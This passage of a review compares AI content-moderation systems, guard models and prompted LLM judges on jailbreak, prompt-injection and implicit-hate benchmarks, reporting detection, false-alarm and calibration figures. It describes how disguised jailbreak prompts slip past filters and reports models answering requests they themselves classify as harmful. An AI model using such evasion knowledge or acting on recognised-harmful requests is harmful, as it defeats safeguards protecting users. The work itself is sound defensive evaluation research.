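The most obvious objection to BELLS is that it tests LLM Guard and Prompt Guard on plain harmful questions, which these jailbreak detectors were never meant to flag. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use faces every kind of misuse, and that developers should state and test the scope of their products. This is a fair answer for an operator who plans to rely on one filter alone. But the score is still a poor measure of jailbreak detection, since half of the weight for catching harm goes to a task outside these detectors' purpose.

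The study also covered only five products. The researchers chose ones that were prominent, accessible and absent from an earlier benchmark, and they accept that their findings may not apply to others. They didn't test Google's ShieldGemma or IBM's Granite Guardian, one version of which did best on unfamiliar prompts in Young's study.

The researchers say they added Llama Guard 4 to check whether their conclusion held even for a leading moderation model, but they tested it only on the plain prompts. It caught about 63% of the plain harmful requests, averaged over the 11 categories, while the six newer judges caught between 75% and 86%. This supports their conclusion for plain requests, but the conclusion remains untested for guard models on jailbreaks. Another commenter on the blog post, who co-authored a study called STACK, reported that prompted models clearly beat guard models of similar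 size in that study, even after adjusting for false alarms.

The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2025, on models that are now old, and expected newer models to strengthen the result. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it produced the first set of labels. People checked the borderline and harmful prompts afterwards, so any remaining bias would mostly affect GPT-4's low false-alarm rate. DeepSeek V3, which did not have this advantage, had an even lower false-alarm rate.

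The harmless prompts were also easy, such as asking what to do about a snake bite or whether the model has heard of the word "schadenfreude". A commenter pointed out that prompted models tend to find far-fetched harms in ordinary requests, and that prompts this innocent wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Newer judges and harder false-alarm tests

The follow-up study, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), dealt with several of these objections. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and reported results separately for plain requests, jailbreak prompts and prompt injections. It also counted a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, so a detector that flags such a request because of its wrapper now produces a false positive.

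The judges no longer led on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model, caught 94.9% with no false alarms. As judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and the small Ministral 3B caught 92.9%, neither significantly different from Qwen3Guard. Much of the judges' lead on plain requests in 2025 therefore probably came from the choice of products tested. However, the new test leaves out borderline prompts, so it can't distinguish good systems from very good ones.

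To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues disguised 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests with 13 techniques, which gave 6,406 prompts. They added three other collections and ran 14 judges and five dedicated detectors on all four. The table shows averages over the four collections for one of the detectors and six of the judges.

| System | Harmful jailbreak prompts caught | Harmless requests in wrappers flagged |
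|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 76.6% | 25.6% |
| Ministral 3B as judge | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Ministral 14B as judge | 68.3% | 9.7% |

The judges had a higher median detection rate than the detectors on three of the four collections, and a lower median false-alarm rate (14.2% compared with 50.4%). Lakera Guard caught more jailbreak prompts than any judge, but only because it flagged nearly every prompt that came in a wrapper.

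The false-alarm rates are less reliable than the detection rates. One of the four collections, BET, has only one harmless request, repeated in hundreds of different jailbreak wrappers, so a system that misjudges that request could produce hundreds of false alarms. BET alone raised Prompt Guard 2's average false-alarm rate above 25%. These rates also don't show how many ordinary users a detector would block, because few ordinary prompts come in a jailbreak wrapper.

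The prediction that newer models would do better was only half right. In six comparisons between related models, the newer or larger one had fewer false alarms in five, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. GPT-5.4 looks like GPT-5.2 with a slightly higher threshold for flagging a prompt. Sonnet 4.6 improves on Sonnet 4.5, since it caught about as many attacks with little more than half as many false alarms. Judges also miss some kinds of attack that detectors catch more often. On one class of visual disguise, the median judge caught 10.1% of prompts, compared with 43.1% for the median detector, though the two detectors that did catch this class also flagged most of the harmless versions.

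The judges led except on prompt injection, where PIGuard, a dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while the best judge caught 69.2%. However, the judges had been prompted to look for harm, and an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about injection might narrow the gap.

Their study also shows how test data can favour a particular judge. An uncensored model from the Mistral family wrote the synthetic prompts. In the first run, Ministral 3B, which belongs to the same family, caught about 97% of harmful requests and beat every other system by a wide margin. After the researchers had another model paraphrase the prompts, Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

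As in 2025, the jailbreak test did not include the guard models, because the researchers ran each specialised system only on its main task. Qwen3Guard's result on plain requests does not show how well it would catch jailbreak prompts, since the same model caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts in Young's study.

### Checking the response as well as the prompt

A filter that misses a jailbreak prompt can still catch the chatbot's response. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both stages with 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on similar topics. The researchers used ten published attack methods against seven chatbots, and counted an attempt as getting past a filter only if the filter missed both the prompt and the response. This study does include a guard model, along with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a judge.

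The last column below averages results over eight attack methods against one of the chatbots, Qwen2.5 7B. The other two columns cover prompts without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Plain harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreak attempts passed at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 77% | 5% | 27% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 11% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 32% |
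| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | under 1% |
| o3 as judge | 99% | 14% | 1% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack technique can be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies that tested chatbots without filters may have exaggerated the danger. The first claim is almost guaranteed to be true, because one of the filters, Prompt Guard, flagged every harmless prompt in the test. An operator who blocked whatever any filter flagged would therefore block all of those harmless prompts too.

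The result for o3 is stronger evidence that judges catch more jailbreak prompts. It alone stopped about 99% of the attempts in the table, but it also flagged 14% of harmless prompts. The share of attempts it let through stayed under 5% for most combinations of attack and chatbot and reached 9% for one attack on the two Llama models. Llama Guard let through about ten times as many attempts but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. The gap in missed attempts would probably be smaller if both had the same false-alarm rate, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

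The harmless prompts were much harder to classify than those in BELLS, which makes the 14% look worse than it would on everyday traffic. Many mention bombs, suicide or the Nazi party in a historical context. At least one label is doubtful, because the "harmless" set includes a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely.

Checking responses helped the specialised systems most when the prompt was hard to read. For an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks, OpenAI's moderation endpoint caught 4% of the prompts but 44% of the responses from Qwen2.5. Llama Guard caught 43% of the prompts and 74% of the responses, and missed both in only 20% of the attempts.

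The pass rates include attempts that the chatbot refused, so not every pass was a successful attack. One story-based attack got 27% of its attempts past OpenAI's endpoint but never got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5. However, most of the attack methods were designed to fool a chatbot, not a filter. Attackers who knew about the filter could adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably achieve a higher pass rate.

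### No system leads in every category

Average detection rates hide large differences between kinds of harm. In BELLS, all six newer judges caught every plain request about weapons of mass destruction, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%. On requests for expert advice, such as medical or legal questions, Llama Guard 4 caught 47% and Lakera Guard 43%, while the six judges caught between 3% and 30%. Each category has 30 prompts, so the 17-point gap between Llama Guard 4 and the best judge is only five prompts, but all six judges did badly. Lakera Guard did best on requests about government decision-making.

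The judges probably missed many requests for specialised advice because they had no policy that classed such requests as harmful, as the benchmark does, whereas Llama Guard has a category for them. With a written policy, a judge might have caught many more.

Guard models also differ from one another. *GuardSet-X* (2025) compared 19 of them and found that many had F1 scores that varied widely across risk categories. Newer models covered more kinds of harm but sometimes did worse on the common ones. Attacks optimised against the guard models worked on all of them.

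Judges have an advantage on categories that no guard model was trained on. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested how well several fine-tuned models, including Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, applied custom criteria. It calls these models specialised judges. On average, all of them did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size with a basic prompt, and ShieldGemma did about as well as random guessing.

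On familiar categories, a new specialised system can beat current judges. *Iris Content Guard* allowed every model the same 5% false-alarm rate, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Its guard model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Its lead on requests was often small. In the self-harm category, it caught 70 of 93 requests, while the best rival, the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B, caught 64. It caught 69 of 74 self-harm responses, against 38 for the best rival, GLM-5.3-Flash. The guard model's developers ran this test themselves, and it measures harmful content in general, with no separate figure for jailbreaks.

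*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also covers recent models. Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells several of the guard models compared, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It tested guard models, OpenAI's moderation endpoint and two judges on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, and concluded that no single system is best. Operators have to decide whether a miss or a false alarm is worse, and how much delay they can accept.

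The two judges were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which Artificial Analysis describes as an exploratory baseline. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard from the same models, but the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the prompt. The safeguard versions received a detailed policy with exceptions and six examples, while the judges received a short instruction. The comparison also scored only prompts and gave no separate result for jailbreaks.

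### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that recognises a harmful request when asked to judge it may still answer the same request when a user sends it. Mariaccia and colleagues gave each prompt to several models twice, once as a text to classify and once as an ordinary message. They use the term "metacognitive incoherence" for a mismatch between a model's verdict and its behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed this mismatch on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok 2 each showed it on more than half.

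The paper's abstract presents these figures as the share of recognised harmful requests that the models answered. The chart behind them also counts cases where a model calls a prompt harmless and then refuses it, so the true share is lower by an unknown amount. Some prompts were also borderline, such as a question about where to get a free copy of Photoshop. It isn't a failure if a model calls this question harmful and then suggests a legal free alternative.

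Even so, the gap is large enough to matter. A judge has to label a text, whereas a chatbot has been trained to be helpful as well as safe, and a jailbreak prompt gives it instructions to follow. An operator could therefore make a chatbot safer by having the same model first classify each prompt, then answer only those it classifies as harmless. The researchers recommend this kind of arrangement. They also tried a vote among three judges on 100 prompts, which raised the detection rate from 90% for the best single judge to 94%, a difference of a few prompts at most.

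The gap also means that a chatbot's safety record is a poor guide to how well it judges prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including requests that use common jailbreak techniques. A model could score badly on this index and still judge well, as Grok 2 did in BELLS.

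## Do judges catch more implicit harm, and how much harmless text do they flag?

Good judges catch much more implicit harm than toxicity classifiers do, but many judges also flag a lot of harmless text. Missed harm and false alarms need to be measured together, because a system that flags every mention of a minority also catches all implicit hate against minorities. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models as judges on statements from ToxiGen. The best one caught 95% of the toxic statements and flagged 19% of the harmless ones, while another caught 99% but flagged 94%. Guard models raise fewer false alarms on average, though some miss a third or more of the harm. The evidence on the newest judges comes mostly from tests that mix implicit and explicit hate.

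### Both errors on balanced tests

Hu took about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. ToxiGen focuses most on implicit harm. The others are BeaverTails (chatbot responses), Aegis (conversations with chatbots), WildGuard (prompts, including jailbreaks), XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and harmful counterparts), ToxiChat (Reddit conversations, unrelated to ToxicChat) and Ethics (descriptions of moral and immoral actions). Each judge received the same instruction and chose option A to flag an item or option B to pass it.

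The table gives the miss rate first and the false-alarm rate second, in per cent. Hu publishes separate ToxiGen results only for the first six models.

| Judge | All seven benchmarks | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8.7 / 18.6 | 5 / 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.5 / 27.2 | 2 / 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1 / 15.1 | 28 / 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2 / 40.3 | 0 / 61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.1 / 9.8 | 72 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 / 84.8 | 1 / 94 |
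| gpt-5.4-mini | 19.4 / 9.7 | – |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 24.9 / 5.7 | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 20.8 / 16.5 | – |

OLMo missed most of the toxic ToxiGen statements and flagged almost no harmless ones, much like Perspective in the audit of commercial APIs. A general-purpose model therefore does not necessarily catch implied meaning. OLMo did not flag the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, while Gemma and Mistral did. But Mistral also flagged a sentence in which someone describes how hard it was to come out to their parents. Mistral caught every toxic ToxiGen statement partly because it flagged most statements, toxic or not.

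Hu's ToxiGen sample is easier than ToxiGen as a whole because it leaves out statements that annotators rated in the middle of the toxicity scale. It also has only 100 toxic and 100 harmless statements, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

Hu shows how the choice of judge depends on how common harm is, using the expected cost per text

*R* = (1 − *π*) × false-alarm rate + *π* × *λ* × miss rate,

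where *π* is the share of texts that are harmful and *λ* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. At *π* = 0.05 and *λ* = 1, OLMo costs 0.12 and Qwen2.5 32B costs 0.18, so OLMo looks better despite missing more than half of the harm. However, a program that flagged nothing would cost only 0.05. On mostly harmless traffic, both judges are worse than no moderation unless a miss costs several times as much as a false alarm.

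### An answer letter can change the result

Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate of 85% is partly due to its tendency to choose answer A. Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, so that B instead of A meant "flag". Llama's average false-alarm rate on them fell from 88% to 37%, while its average miss rate rose only from 7% to 11%. Rewording the policy also reduced its false alarms, but by less.

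OLMo changed even more on the Ethics items. With the original letters, it missed 80% of the immoral actions and flagged 3% of the acceptable ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and flagged 73%. Hu doesn't report the same experiment on ToxiGen, so it's unclear how much of the models' behaviour there comes from the answer format. An operator who wants to use a small judge should at least test it with the answers in both orders.

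Llama's errors also became more balanced after further training. R1-Distill-Llama 8B is a version of the same model, trained on a larger model's outputs to reason, and Hu let it reason before giving a verdict. It flagged 17% of harmless items and missed 21% of harmful ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of the extra training from that of reasoning before the verdict.

### Guard models on the same items

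Hu also ran four guard models on the same items, except those from the Ethics benchmark, because these models aren't meant to detect immoral actions. In the table below, the rows for individual judges show averages of Hu's results on the same six benchmarks.

| System | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 11% | 13% |
| Aegis 7B | 17% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 35% | 5% |
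| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B as judge | 9% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B as judge | 8% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 9% | 82% |
| Average of the six open judges | 18% | 33% |

Llama 3.1 8B raises the judges' average false-alarm rate above that of most judges. Without it, the average drops to 23%, which is still higher than any guard model's rate.

WildGuard has the lowest combined error rate in the table, but its training data overlaps with the benchmark of the same name. Even if it made no errors on that benchmark, it would have missed 13% of harmful text and flagged 16% of harmless text on the other five. Qwen2.5 32B missed 8% and flagged 21% on those five, so the two would be about equally good overall. WildGuard has the advantage of being much smaller.

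Two guard models have direct counterparts among the judges. ShieldGemma's is Gemma 2, and Llama Guard 3's is Llama 3.1, the model Meta built it on. Llama Guard 3 flags far less harmless text than the prompted Llama 3.1 but misses more harmful text. In total, it makes fewer than half as many errors. ShieldGemma makes more errors than the prompted Gemma 2, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu notes that it missed most of the harms in BeaverTails.

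These averages don't settle which kind of system handles implicit harm better, since Hu gives no separate ToxiGen results for the guard models.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Hu measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

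ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of verdicts in group *i*, and *N* is the total. Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

All six open judges were overconfident. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.368 for Llama, compared with 0.076 to 0.178 for the guard models. These figures are based on the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers. When Hu instead asked the judges to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, every judge was better calibrated.

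A judge can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. OLMo missed more than half of the harm, but its calibration error was only 0.127 because its confidence in its verdicts was lower. An average can also hide a large error on one kind of text. Llama's calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, which it usually flagged with high confidence.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. The standard method, temperature scaling, converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and divides them by a number *T* chosen on labelled examples. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident. For Gemma, the best *T* was about 6.2. When Gemma is 99% confident, its log-odds are 4.6. Dividing by 6.2 gives 0.74, which converts back to a confidence of 68%. The method reduced the judges' calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

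Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdicts, because dividing the logits by a positive number can't move a probability across 50%. It therefore doesn't fix misses or false alarms, but it makes the scores more meaningful to operators who want to set a threshold or send uncertain texts to a person. Operators may need to repeat the correction for each kind of text. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing posts to review in several tests, but it wasn't consistently calibrated.

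### Larger models

Most of the models Hu tested are small, and many are old. The six open judges have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the two commercial ones are "mini" versions. Hu also used two larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to check the labels on 150 items. Judging by the reported agreement, they matched about 95% and 93% of the labels, whereas gpt-5.4-mini was 86% accurate in the main test.

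That is encouraging for large judges, but the larger models were given a written policy and tested on far fewer items. The check also left out ToxiGen, so it provides no direct evidence about implicit hate.

Becker and colleagues similarly tested a newer small model, GPT-5-mini, against HateBench's original human labels. The model missed 8% of the hateful texts and flagged 18% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 0.865, almost identical to the 0.864 that the original HateBench study reported for the best specialised detector. The model's F1 was lowest on texts about Asian and Black people, at 0.75 and 0.76, and highest on texts about Christians, at 0.96. Differences in how many texts about each group were hateful could explain part of that gap.

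### Newer judges on four hate speech datasets

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on four datasets. Dynamic, which other papers call DynaHate, contains texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers. MHS contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. HateCheck contains short test cases for particular skills, such as recognising counter-speech.

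The researchers compared the two judges with CoPE, a guard model trained to apply whatever policy it receives, and with six "decision models", which, like Jev, pick an answer from a list. Decision models aren't trained specifically for moderation, so they are closer to judges than to guard models. The table gives macro F1 for the OpenAI models, CoPE and the two decision models that led on at least one dataset.

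| System | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 | 0.682 | 0.776 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| Jev (decision model) | 0.826 | 0.691 | 0.738 | 0.960 |
| Decider (decision model) | 0.586 | 0.801 | 0.677 | 0.730 |
| CoPE (guard model) | 0.826 | 0.676 | 0.641 | 0.936 |

GPT-6 Sol led on three of the four datasets, but the commercial models' lead over every decision model was statistically significant only on Dynamic. On MHS, the much smaller Decider was well ahead of both commercial models. Sol clearly outperformed CoPE on Dynamic and HateXplain but was about level with it on MHS.

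The two OpenAI models have very different false alarm rates, which the F1 scores don't show. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the 594 hateful posts, but only 49% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 44% of the 1,330 other posts. Sol caught 78% of the hateful posts and flagged about 20% of the others.

Many of these false alarms were probably posts that were offensive but not hateful. HateXplain separates hate speech from offensive language, but in the main test both offensive and normal posts count as "non-hate". When the researchers asked for all three labels, Sol labelled 42% of offensive posts as hate. If it did the same in the main test, offensive posts would account for about 230 of its roughly 260 false alarms, and it would have flagged only about 4% of normal posts. A platform that also wants to remove offensive posts would hardly consider those 230 mistakes.

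Training on a dataset's own labels also gave an advantage in the three-way test. Sol had a macro F1 of 0.604, compared with 0.629 for a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and 0.639 for a very simple classifier that weighs words and short strings of letters. These gaps are small for a test of 1,000 posts, but DistilBERT also scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the two-way versions of HateXplain and MHS after training on each, above both OpenAI models. The people who labelled the data drew the line between offensive and hateful partly by convention, and a classifier can learn that convention from examples.

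The same classifiers did very badly on other datasets. On HateCheck, DistilBERT scored 0.273 when trained on MHS and 0.334 when trained on HateXplain, while a program that flagged nothing would score 0.238. Judges therefore have a large advantage over a small classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on, even if it beats them on the one it was trained on.

Giving the decision models and CoPE a dataset's own definition of hate speech didn't reliably help. It changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, but results improved significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons and got significantly worse in another 8. Breaking the definition into separate questions, such as whether a text targets a group and whether it is abusive, didn't significantly improve either OpenAI model. On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, both models caught more hate this way but also raised more false alarms.

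Moving the threshold sometimes worked better. The researchers used 200 labelled texts to choose a new threshold for a judge based on the open model Qwen3.5 4B. The judge's macro F1 rose from 0.674 to 0.718 on Dynamic and from 0.688 to 0.737 on HateXplain, but fell slightly on MHS.

None of these four datasets isolates implicit harm. Dynamic includes a category for subtle hostility, but the paper doesn't report how much of it the OpenAI models caught. The datasets are also public, and the researchers can't rule out that some models saw them in training.

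### Specialists trained on implicit hate

A specialised system can learn to detect implicit hate fairly well if it starts from a strong enough language model. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) used embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They added a small classifier that takes those numbers as input and fine-tuned the whole system on examples of hate.

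One of their training sets was the Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC), which contains tweets from American extremist groups with the explicit hate removed. The table shows the macro F1 of NV-Embed, a seven-billion-parameter embedding model, when trained either on each test set's own data or on IHC alone. The last column shows LAHN, an older method based on the much smaller RoBERTa.

| Test set | NV-Embed, trained on the same dataset | NV-Embed, trained on IHC | LAHN, trained on IHC |
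|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.806 |
| SBIC | 0.870 | 0.770 | 0.640 |
| DynaHate | 0.904 | 0.726 | 0.495 |
| ToxiGen | 0.867 | 0.848 | 0.645 |

NV-Embed was hardly better than LAHN on IHC itself, but it scored 13 to 23 points higher on the other datasets. This fits the argument for judges, that broad prior training helps a system recognise harm its moderation data didn't cover. NV-Embed still scored lower on the other datasets than it did when trained on them, and the drop varied widely, from 2 points on ToxiGen to 10 on SBIC and 18 on DynaHate.

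The classifier also learned some common shortcuts. It tended to label harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful, and hateful tweets about the American right as harmless. Some of its confident errors were on tweets whose original labels looked wrong.

Cheremetiev and colleagues say that prompted language models usually do worse than fine-tuned ones, but they base this on earlier work with models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They didn't test prompted models themselves, and they fine-tuned the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3 models in their experiments. Qwen3 8B trained on IHC reached only 0.714 on ToxiGen, which suggests that a general-purpose model isn't always the best starting point for a specialist. This result provides little evidence of how well Qwen3 would do as a prompted judge.

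Newer results make the general claim doubtful. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.897 on Dynamic without training for the task, close to the 0.904 that NV-Embed reached after training on the same dataset. NV-Embed's test may also have been easier. Many texts in Dynamic are slightly edited versions of others. Paschalides and colleagues removed training texts related to test texts, but Cheremetiev and colleagues don't mention doing so.

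### Seven systems on the same sentences

Different systems can give the same sentence very different scores. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared three moderation APIs (Perspective and the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral) with four judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into templates such as "All [group] are criminals", sometimes adding a call to exclude or attack the group.

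On the hostile sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's endpoint, and the judges' averages fell between those two. The systems agreed most about hate based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and least about groups defined by education, class or interests. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's endpoint averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's averaged 0.42.

These gaps don't translate directly into different verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's endpoint flags a text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a text that both scored at 0.5. The judges rated each sentence from 1 to 10, and the researchers apparently rescaled these ratings so that a 5, defined in the prompt as moderate hate speech, became 0.44. On that scale, GPT-4o's average of 0.57 means it rated the typical sentence as more than moderately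 hateful.

A low score isn't always an error either. The groups include Nazis and Ku Klux Klan members, so the templates produce sentences such as "Some Nazis are violent", which few people would call hate speech. The study has no human labels to show which low scores are errors. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, the researchers have been working on a comparison with human judgements.

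Fasching and Lelkes also used sentences of praise to test for false alarms. Most systems gave those without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's endpoint averaged about 0.1. The four judges and OpenAI's endpoint were therefore less likely to treat the mere mention of a group as hate.

Praise can also be harmful. Mistral's endpoint scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. "All KKK members are great people" endorses a violent racist organisation without a slur or a threat, so it is a good example of implicit harm. The paper counts Mistral's high scores as false positives, but Dynamic's definition of hate explicitly covers support for hateful groups. Under that definition, Mistral's endpoint was right and OpenAI's missed the harm.

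Fasching and Lelkes use "implicit hate" differently, to mean praise that contains a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored such sentences with anti-Black slurs between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's endpoint scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Apparently, Claude treated the slur as harmful regardless of the rest of the sentence, while OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the praise.

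Which approach is right depends on the speaker. The templates don't identify one, so they can't show which system handles reclaimed slurs better.

The judges also used different cut-offs for different groups. Claude and GPT-4o flagged almost everything that contained the most severe slurs, even when they gave it a low score. Mistral Large flagged sentences about Christians at a score of about 0.4 but flagged sentences with anti-Black slurs only above 0.6. It often refused to score sentences with slurs, so its results are less reliable.

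Each judge's verdicts were consistent across ten different prompts, with agreement above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The small judges in Hu's test were much less consistent, but these models were larger and the sentences were simple. The larger models' disagreement with one another seems to come more from different definitions of hate speech than from the wording of the prompt.

### Whose judgement decides what is an error?

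Miss rates and false-alarm rates depend on the labels, and people often disagree about implicit harm. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked 828 annotators in the United States to rate statements from ToxiGen about eight groups. Each statement received three ratings from members of the group it concerned and three from other people. The annotators also rated versions with an invented comment before and after the statement.

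Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these disagreements, outsiders saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people, Black people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

Suvarna and colleagues treated the members' ratings as correct and tested ten systems on 669 posts:

| System | Accuracy |
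|---|---|
| o4-mini as judge | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 69.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B as judge | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B as judge | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 64.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 58.7% |
| Perspective API | 58.6% |

About 40% of the posts in the dataset are toxic by the members' ratings, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective was no more accurate. The best judges were clearly ahead of both moderation APIs but not clearly ahead of Llama Guard 3, because one percentage point is only about seven posts.

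Despite their low scores, the best judges came almost as close to the members' labels as human outsiders did. If outsiders and members disagree on 27.5% of posts, the outsiders' labels are only 72.5% accurate by the same standard. Members also disagree among themselves, so no system could match every member's view.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the members' labels brought it closer still, raising its accuracy from 64.3% to 75.2%. Most of that gain came from training on similar posts, since outsiders' labels raised accuracy to 72.3% and a majority vote of both groups raised it to 74.9%. Suvarna and colleagues take the improvement from members' labels as evidence that the source of the labels matters, but those labels beat the majority vote by about two posts in the test.

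Adding surrounding comments to the posts lowered o4-mini's accuracy to 65.2% and GPT-4o's to 64.2%, although more context should make the meaning clearer. The comments also changed some human ratings, more often to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and more often to harmless for posts about the other groups. GPT-4o wrote the comments, so real conversations might affect judges and annotators differently.

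## How reliable are automated verdicts on unfamiliar or misleading text?

Researchers who test jailbreak prompts usually use a grader to decide which ones worked. The grader can be a guard model, a fine-tuned classifier or a prompted judge. It reads the original request and the chatbot's response, then decides whether the response gives the harmful help requested. The share of attempts it counts as successful is the attack success rate, the main figure in most papers on jailbreaks. A grader that misses harm therefore makes the chatbot look safer than it is, while one that wrongly flags harmless responses makes the attack look stronger.

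The best graders agree with people about nine times in ten on standard test sets. On harder responses, some do little better than chance, and small prompted judges can miss nearly all the harm.

### Harmful tone and useful content

Mu (2026) argues in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that toxicity scores are a poor measure of whether a jailbreak worked, because a response can be offensive without giving harmful help, and the reverse. A toxicity classifier would probably flag a response in which a chatbot playing a gangster swears but doesn't explain how to steal anything, and pass one that explains it in neutral language, although only the second helps a thief.

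Checking for a refusal isn't enough either. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a chatbot that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The chatbot warned parents about the danger instead, but a program that searched for standard refusal phrases found none and counted the attack as successful. Other responses agree to help but offer nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built their grader, StrongREJECT, with these in mind, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*.

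Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak, so a grader can be accurate by one standard and wrong by another. If a chatbot confidently gives instructions that wouldn't work, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, count the response as harmful because the chatbot tried to comply. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, require the instructions to be correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. The first standard suits a developer who wants to know whether safety training held, and the second suits someone estimating the damage an attacker could do.

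### The same answer in another style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone changes a grader's verdict. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench, half of them harmful, and had a language model write three versions of each, one as a bullet list, one in a formal news tone and one as a story. A human annotator labelled the new versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so any large change in a grader's errors comes from the style.

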